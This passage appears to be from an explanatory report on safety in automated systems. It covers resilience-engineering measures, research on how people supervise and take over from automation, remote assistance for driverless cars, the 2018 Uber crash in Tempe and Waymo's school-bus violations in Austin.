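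In a second analysis, they trained and tested a neural network on 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet during the approach. The network estimated the probability of this outcome throughout the descent. The researchers then looked for flights that ended normally despite a high estimate. In one of them, the estimate fell sharply after the selected speed was reduced. They interpret this as the crew preventing a problem, but a false alarm could also involve a high estimate, a routine adjustment and a normal approach. To tell the two apart, they would need similar flights in which the crew made no adjustment.

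The best-known figure linked to this work is that pilots intervene 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) presented the numbers behind it as a thought experiment. Airlines worldwide had 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents from 2007 to 2016. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they intervened about 48.8 million times, or 157,000 times for each of those 310 accidents. The US pilots' union, ALPA, used the ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024).

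Many of these malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing, so the ratio doesn't show how many accidents pilots prevented for each one involving human error. It is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900, or 16 for every accident involving human error. At one in a million, they would have prevented only 49. Nobody knows the true share, although one in 157,000 seems a low threshold. Designers who want to replace pilots need to know the share, because their system would have to handle those malfunctions too.

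### Experiments with human-autonomy teams

Grimm and colleagues tested whether teams that reorganise faster after a failure also perform better. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. The navigator and photographer were told that the pilot was an autonomous agent, but a trained experimenter played the part so that the researchers could control its failures. Twenty-two teams took part in the first experiment and 30 in the second.

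In an "automation failure", a crew member's screen stopped showing information such as altitude and speed. In an "autonomy failure", the supposed agent misunderstood messages or flew on before the photographer had finished. The second experiment added combined failures, a gradual loss of all screens, and a cut in communication. Both experiments ended with a simulated cyberattack.

To measure reorganisation, the researchers recorded the state of the aircraft, the controls and the chat every second. They then calculated the entropy of these states over the preceding two minutes:

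H = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ

where pₙ is the share of time spent in state n. Entropy is zero if nothing changes and 2 bits if the system spends equal time in four states. For each failure, they measured how long entropy took to become unusually high, to peak and to return to ordinary levels. They called these relaxation times. The threshold for "unusually high" came from the same failure period, which ensured that every failure produced a result but also means that some values had to count as high.

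In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than during routine flight. But the best teams did not reorganise more than the worst, so a large change in behaviour is not in itself a sign of resilience.

The results for speed were mixed. In the first experiment, teams whose aircraft settled sooner after an autonomy failure photographed the target more efficiently. The correlations were about −0.32 to −0.33, so relaxation time accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The researchers had calculated 192 correlations, of which about ten would be significant by chance, so they concentrated on the larger ones. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, and teams with longer relaxation times after autonomy failures tended to have higher mission scores. Teams that reorganised faster did tend to perform better in the combined failures and the cyberattack, with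 correlations as strong as about −0.53.

Training also had unexpected effects. Ten teams practised exchanging information promptly to help them handle automation failures. Among these teams, those that reorganised more slowly after such failures tended to have higher mission scores.

The experiments also show that measuring resilience as recovery can give a better team a lower score. Grimm and colleagues subtracted a team's efficiency on the target affected by the failure from its efficiency on the next one. One team went from 622 to 935 and gained 313 points, while another went from 938 to 974 and gained only 36. A team that does badly on both targets also gets a low score. Anyone using such a measure therefore needs to report performance during the failure as well as the improvement afterwards.

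### Can resilience be a number?

Paglioni and colleagues proposed a more general formula in January 2026, with power, water and other infrastructure in mind:

ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_recovery / (t_mission − t_failure))

Here q is how far the recovered system falls short of its condition when new, t_recovery is how long recovery takes, t_mission is the planned length of the mission and t_failure is when the failure occurs. A system that recovers instantly and completely scores 1, and one that does not recover before the mission ends scores 0.

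Suppose a robotaxi breaks down two hours into a ten-hour shift, takes two hours to recover and returns at 90% of its original reliability. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 2/8), or about 0.68. If it breaks down after seven hours instead and recovers just as well, its score falls to 0.3, only because the failure came later.

The formula also gives faster responses a higher score, though speed is not always safe. The Cruise taxi would have scored lower for waiting until somebody had looked under the car, unless q included the danger to the woman. Paglioni and colleagues say that their formula still needs validation and covers only what happens after a failure, not anticipation or planning.

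Separate measures avoid some of these problems. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, suggested three for uncrewed ships: how much the ship reduces the frequency of disruptions, how much capacity it loses in one, and how quickly and fully it recovers. They point out that many approaches to resilience rely on a person to notice a problem and find a workaround, but an uncrewed ship at sea needs its own means of doing both. Their proposal is still a concept and has no trial results.

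The choice of measure can also reverse a design decision. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) gives the example of a power grid with a 10% chance of losing 15 megawatt-hours in a small blackout and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 in a large one. Preventing the small blackout cuts the chance of any blackout from 11% to 1%, but the expected loss falls only from 11.5 to 10 megawatt-hours. Preventing the large one cuts the expected loss to 1.5 megawatt-hours but leaves a 10% chance of a blackout. An engineer concerned with reliability would therefore prevent the small blackout, while one concerned with risk would prevent the large one. Eisenberg and Alderson regard resilience as a different kind of concept, a way to compare how designs perform under disturbance, and argue against treating reliability, risk and resilience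 as interchangeable.

### Has it reduced accidents?

No controlled study appears to have shown that a resilience engineering programme reduced accidents. NASA's study identified strategies, and Grimm and colleagues measured performance in a simulator. Paglioni and colleagues, citing a 2018 review of the field by Patriarca and others, say that researchers still have basic problems defining, modelling and quantifying resilience.

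Hospitals have also taken up these ideas. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research, lists studies of Safety-II behaviour in a children's intensive care unit and of accountability in relation to work as done. Such studies can show how staff adapt, but researchers would have to compare rates of harm with and without a change in practice to show that patients are safer.

Airline accidents are too rare to show quickly whether resilience engineering prevents them. At the worldwide rate for 2007 to 2016, an airline with a million flights a year would expect about 1.6 accidents annually. If a new programme halved that rate, the airline would still need about seven years for an even chance of a statistically significant result. Holbrook and colleagues add that an aviation system changes in thousands of other ways over that time, so nobody could confidently credit the programme. Resilience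 engineering has not been proven to reduce accidents, but this lack of evidence doesn't show that it fails.

### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-edited the founding book on resilience engineering, later became a sharp critic of the field. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The methods in earlier sections support her argument as far as design is concerned, because engineers who draw a bow-tie or calculate a safe following distance are analysing hazards before an accident rather than only reacting to past ones. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) also criticises Safety-II, which he groups with movements such as "Safety Differently".

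The best reply is that Hollnagel's description fits incident reporting much better than design. The imbalance between 47 categories for problems and four for controllers' actions is an example. A safety department can design carefully against future hazards and still learn almost nothing from successful work.

Leveson also objects to relying on people to adapt. She thinks designers who depend on this have not done their job of controlling hazards, according to *safe by design* (2020), a post about the dispute on the blog Surfing Complexity. Resilience engineers answer that designs are always incomplete, so some adaptation is unavoidable. The two positions suit different hazards. Once a company knows that a taxi may drag someone after a collision, it should change the software rather than count on remote staff to intervene. Before anyone has thought of that danger, a person who can see the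 scene and stop the car may be the only protection.

Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including its organisations. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel* notes that it draws on models and methods from the Second World War. In *Safety-III*, a 2026 paper on health care, Leveson credits this kind of systems approach with significantly lower accident rates in aviation and other industries. Like any claim for Safety-II, this is hard to establish because those industries changed many other things at the same time.

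According to AHRQ's summary, the risk researcher Terje Aven brought risk science into the comparison of the three approaches in 2022, arguing that combining it with safety science gives a fuller understanding of them. This weakens the contrast between managing risk and being resilient, which is sharpest when risk analysis means a fixed list of failures with fixed probabilities. Analysts who update their models and state their uncertainty already do some of what resilience engineers ask for. Resilience engineers can reply that someone still has to handle events that no model includes.

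Another criticism is that resilience engineering adds little to the theory of high-reliability organisations, which grew out of studies of groups that do dangerous work with few accidents. Paglioni and colleagues list the principles of such organisations, including a constant search for possible failures, reluctance to simplify and close attention to operations. These overlap heavily with monitoring and anticipating. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider the older theory's conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

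Resilience engineers have added to the older high-reliability principles by developing methods for analysing individual tasks, treating machines as part of the team and proposing a theory of how capacity runs out. These additions are relevant to a remote assistance centre, where the staff may follow every high-reliability principle and still have more cars waiting than they can help. It is not yet known whether the additions make an organisation safer than the older principles alone.

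## How well do people supervise automation and take over from it?

Resilience engineers value people because people can handle events that no designer foresaw, but automation makes this harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must then handle the hardest cases without the routine work that used to keep them practised and attentive.

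Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may also overshoot, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in a sudden emergency.

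The problem may also grow over the years. The first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, but later generations would not have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, with few measurements, but experimenters have tested several of its claims.

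### Awareness, vigilance and overreliance

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, to help with a navigation task. When the program failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since a person takes in less when checking an answer than when working it out.

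Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge cites this work to argue that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This claim goes further than Mackworth's results, since people still caught about three in four double steps after the first half-hour, but missing one in four is far too many when the fault is rare and dangerous.

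Overreliance has a different cause. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. For some participants the program always caught the same number, either 14 or 9 of the 16, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9.

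People with the alternating program were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant program caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the better and worse versions. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-program group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found the same pattern with 40 people, after about 20 minutes of automation. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the program's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. They evidently could monitor it, but they gave their attention to the tasks that needed it more. That is reasonable when the program is dependable, and telling people to watch it more closely may make them worse at their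 other tasks.

Drivers adjust their reliance on automation to some conditions. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch cruise control on and off in a simulator. They used it for a smaller share of the time in complex traffic, but doing mental arithmetic had no significant effect on their use. Drivers may therefore respond to a difficult road without allowing for their own distraction. But the sample was small, and the brake pedal did not work while cruise control was on, which may have discouraged people from using it in busy traffic.

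### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h and sounds an alarm seven seconds before it would hit a crashed vehicle 194 m ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, understand what is wrong and decide whether to brake or change lanes. They may have to put down a phone and move their hands and feet to the controls before they can act. They then have to stabilise the car in its new lane or at its new speed. These steps can overlap, and a startled driver may brake before understanding why the alarm sounded.

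Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm, or from the critical event if there is no alarm, to the driver's first intervention. They commonly count an intervention as turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. Takeover time therefore excludes the time the driver then needs to stabilise the vehicle.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 groups and conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 m. The averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

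To find out what lengthens the time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert without another task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device instead of no task | +0.29 s |
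| A warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

### Why a quick response can be a poor one

Drivers take over much more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers who had three seconds to take over did so in an average of 1.14 seconds, and those who had seven took 3.04. The drivers who had seven seconds still had about four left, compared with less than two for the others.

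Short takeover times are therefore often a sign of urgency. Several of the pooled studies recorded fast responses with dangerously hard braking or steering, especially when drivers were under mental strain or had little time. Hard braking may avoid the obstacle but cause a rear-end collision. Takeover time also doesn't capture all the benefits of a better warning, since warnings that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers faster but could still help them choose the right manoeuvre.

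The average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Researchers left people who never responded out of the averages. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a generally safe time budget.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured the speed and quality of takeovers separately. Their 57 participants each drove nine scenarios in a simulator, combining three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of a memory task. In the task, a blue box moved around a screen and participants pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. An alarm sounded seven seconds before a would-be collision, which drivers had to avoid by changing lanes. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers.

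The researchers tested whether situation awareness or "spare capacity", a driver's ability minus the demands of the task, better explained the results. They measured both using eye tracking and drivers' own ratings. They trained a model to predict each result from basic facts about the driver, such as age and experience, then tested how much adding either measure reduced the model's typical error.

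| Result to predict | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Hardest braking | 3% (not significant) | 13% |
| Shortest time to collision | none | 3% (not significant) |

Awareness seems to help drivers react immediately, while spare capacity is more closely related to how smoothly they handle the car. But neither measure improved predictions of how close drivers came to a collision, arguably the most important outcome for safety. Even with both measures, the typical error in predicting takeover time was still 1.1 seconds, which is a lot when drivers have seven seconds to take over.

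The self-ratings weaken the case for spare capacity because drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover. Someone who had just braked hard may have rated the task as demanding for that reason. Falls in prediction error also do not show how much slower or rougher takeovers became in dense traffic.

### Watching vehicles from a workstation

Supervisors outside the vehicle depend on what their displays show. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether touch could add to or replace a visual display. Eighteen students and researchers monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone, as up to three others converged on it at 15 m/s. They saw the scene on three monitors, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or had both. Hazards could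 appear at eight positions around the car and at 14 around the drone, spread over three altitudes.

After each trial, participants rated their own awareness. The score is their understanding of the situation plus the attention they had available, minus the demands of the situation.

| Average awareness score | Monitors only | Vest only | Monitors and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
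| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Averaged over both vehicles, the vest raised the score by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, with or without the monitors. Participants did not report a significantly higher workload with the vest. They reported a higher workload for the drone than for the car.

The score combines people's own ratings of demand, understanding and available attention, so it does not measure how much they actually knew. With monitors only, it was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car, mostly because the drone task felt harder. Higher ratings of demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and lower ratings of understanding by 2.1, while higher ratings of available attention raised it by 2.4. For the drone, people scored 5.5 points higher with the vest than with the monitors, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand. Ratings of understanding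 improved significantly only when people had both displays.

Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these answers. The simulation gave the vest the hazards' locations, whereas on a real vehicle the vest would depend on detection software. If that software kept triggering vibrations for hazards that weren't there, the wearer might soon stop trusting the vest.

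### One person, several vehicles

The best-known evidence on larger numbers comes from a military simulation. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Situation awareness and three measures of performance fell significantly with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance begins to suffer when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

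If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, it takes up 10% of its supervisor's time, so seven drones reach the 70% limit. If the drones need attention independently of one another, two or more will need it at the same moment about 15% of the time. A storm that affects all of them would make this far more common. The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often they need help and how long each request takes, so being able to supervise 12 missiles on planned routes is little evidence that one person could supervise 12 cars in city traffic.

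Decision support doesn't always increase that number. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which computer advice made the combined performance of operator and computer worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another experiment, Ephrath and Young found that people controlling a single process did better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulation. Support appears to help most when people are already busy and when checking the advice takes less effort than working out the answer.

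### What simulators cannot show

Failures are far more common in these experiments than in real use. In the 1992 gauge experiment, even people with the better program had to step in 12 times an hour. A car that needed its driver once in 1,000 hours would require intervention 12,000 times less often. Liang and colleagues sounded the alarm 30 to 60 seconds into each drive, so their participants had little time to become bored and always knew that an alarm was coming.

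Volunteers in simulators also know that nobody can get hurt, which Zhang and colleagues suggest could make them respond less urgently than on a real road. Simulators may therefore overestimate some takeover times as well as underestimate others. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Comparisons between conditions, such as with and without a phone, are probably more reliable than the times themselves.

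The samples are also too small to measure rare failures. Even if all 4,556 people in the pooled studies had taken over safely once, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about one in 1,500 takeovers under those conditions. A fleet with a thousand takeovers a day could still have a failure every day or two at that rate.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

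The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' analysis took an average of 0.69 seconds to take over, so the employee could have prevented the crash only by watching the road.

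The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and identified her distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed Uber's decisions among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber also kept the car's original emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB criticised the company's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency.

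Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines "misuse" as a person's overreliance on automation, and "abuse" as the introduction of automation by designers and managers without regard for its effects on the people who work with it. They argue that abuse can lead to misuse. In Tempe, Uber had one person watch for long periods over a car that usually needed no help. Vigilance and monitoring decline in these conditions, and Uber did little to check whether she was watching.

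### Which remedies help?

**Attention monitoring.** After the Tempe crash, Uber returned to two-person crews and installed a system that alerted inattentive operators immediately. Such a system would probably have detected the operator looking at a phone, but it can't detect whether someone looking at the road understands what they see. Bainbridge noted a similar limit in plants that made operators keep a log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

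People took over from automation about a second faster the second time, but part of this gain may come from expecting another alarm. For practice, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found no lasting drawback when people alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work, although each group had only six people. Training cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses.

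Zhang and colleagues favour warning drivers earlier over designing new kinds of alarm. Reviews they cite suggest that less than seven seconds is too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over and that ten seconds may be adequate. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds, so its sensors would have to detect a problem at that distance, or other vehicles would have to report it. The software also can't give an earlier warning if it hasn't detected its own error, as was the case for most of the time before the Tempe crash.

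*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation, in which people and machines share a task, as a way to keep people aware of the situation. The 1995 navigation experiment supports this, but sharing the task gives up some of the convenience that people buy automation for.

**Removing the takeover duty.** Schneider and colleagues consider taking the driver out of the loop completely the "cleaner concept". Bainbridge also favoured automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant without one should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

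This is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on an inattentive person to respond usefully within seconds, and it has the strongest case of any of them when hazards are sudden. The car must be able to detect its own limits and stop safely, which the Cruise taxi failed to do after its collision. This remedy also moves some of Bainbridge's hard cases to remote staff, who may first see a stopped car's surroundings when they are called to help.

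## What happens when driverless vehicles ask remote staff for help?

When a driverless car's software can't resolve a situation, it may send a request for help to a remote assistance agent who serves many cars. Unlike a driver who gets a takeover request, the agent hasn't been sitting in the car and has to work out the scene from camera images, sometimes while other cars are also waiting.

### From request to answer

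A typical request has six steps:

1. The software meets something it can't interpret, or something its designers want a person to confirm, such as a traffic light without power.
2. The car slows down or stops, and sends a question together with images of the scene.
3. The request waits until an agent is free.
4. The agent studies the scene and answers, for instance by choosing "yes" or "no" or by drawing a path for the car.
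5. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data, and accepts or rejects it.
6. The car drives on or stays where it is.

When a driverless vehicle asks remote staff for help, its software still does all the steering, braking and accelerating, whereas in remote driving a distant person does these things. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) describes companies working on both approaches. Nissan's system for drawing paths, for example, was inspired by NASA software for supervising robots on other planets.

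Transmission delay is far more serious in remote driving. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 m in 0.3 seconds, so if the images reach the remote driver 0.3 seconds late, the car is already 4 m ahead of where they show it. The steering command also takes time to reach the car. A car that has stopped to ask a question usually loses little from such a delay. It can lose much more time while the request waits for an agent or while the agent tries to understand the scene.

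Remote drivers also can't feel the car's motion or hear its surroundings, and their view is restricted. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested how much a better display helps. Eighteen people, mostly students, steered a car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre obstacle course using camera images, a laser scan of the surroundings, or both. With the combined display they finished faster and reported a lower workload. But they sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, so the conditions were much easier than driving on a busy street over a mobile phone network.

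The car's behaviour while it waits for an answer also affects safety. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car which keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition is properly classed as level 4. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. For four years, Smith has pressed for the SAE J3016 standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

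### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises the answers, which arrived by the end of March. It is a political document by a critic of the industry, and it calls overseas staffing "risky" and the companies' lack of transparency "stunning". The companies' answers are better evidence than the office's conclusions.

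None of the seven companies would say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out whether a company has enough staff or how much of its safety record depends on them. Nearly all the companies stressed that their staff do not drive the vehicles, but Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

The companies were more open about transmission delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

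| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | not reported |
| Zoox | not reported | 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff is trivial for a stopped car, and much shorter than the time an agent needs to read a question.

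Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that some are in the Philippines. Overseas staff must hold a local driving licence but not a US one. Agents who learned to drive elsewhere may be less familiar with US rules, such as those on stopping for school buses, and this seems a greater concern than delay. How much it matters depends on what Waymo teaches its agents and which questions it sends them.

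Every company also said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its software can reject suggestions. This safeguard works if the car has good information of its own, for example when an agent tells it to proceed and its sensors show a pedestrian ahead. It is much weaker when the car asks for help because its sensor data is unclear.

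### School buses in Austin

US school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for buses showing these signals and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the report, the cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

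On 22 September, the date Waymo gives for the first known case, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side, near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

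Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October and installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In a memo of 20 November, the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo had announced the update on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The district's complaint to Waymo listed 19 illegal passes in all, according to The Robot Report. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

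The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, and Waymo refused. In early December, the district lent seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a voluntary recall that month but considered the November update sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

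By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that Waymo could in the meantime have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route them away from school buses. Waymo's filing supports his doubts about counting miles driven on old software towards new software, since the fault appeared with one release, after the fleet had driven 100 million miles.

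Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and cameras on Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 violations a year. Waymo maintains that its cars did better than human drivers to begin with, while Koopman roughly calculates that they did perhaps ten times worse. The answer depends on the cars' share of the traffic that met stopped buses. In the five months to mid-January, about half a school year, human drivers would have committed roughly 3,500 violations. Waymo's cars committed 24, about 0.7% of that number, so they did worse than people if their share of that traffic was below about 0.7%.

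### A wrong answer on 12 January 2026

One of the January violations, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. Its findings in this case are preliminary.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it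 did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office cites this case to dispute the companies' claim that their cars reject unsafe advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether slow transmission had left the agent with outdated images. The agent was in the United States, and the bus had started signalling before the request, so images a fraction of a second old would probably still have shown the signals. The NTSB has not explained the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question or answered too quickly.

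The car also had a reason to doubt the answer, since it had stopped for the bus in the first place. Suppose its software was 90% sure of seeing a school bus with active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the signals are active at

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high for driving past children. If a second agent independently said no, the probability would fall to about 0.4%, although two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake. A car that replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer discards this information. The NTSB has not said how Waymo's software combined the estimate and the answer.

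The November correction could not have prevented this kind of error. It stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to stay stopped, but an agent's wrong answer can still send the car past the bus. Waymo could therefore have fixed the fault it reported and still have violations.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March 2026. The NTSB has not published a probable cause for any of these incidents. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028.

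International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction therefore did not remove every cause, but it may still have had some effect. The cars had the fault for only about two months before the correction, so most incidents could have happened afterwards even at a much lower rate. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

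Waymo replies that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses have cameras, but the Atlanta reports depended on witnesses.

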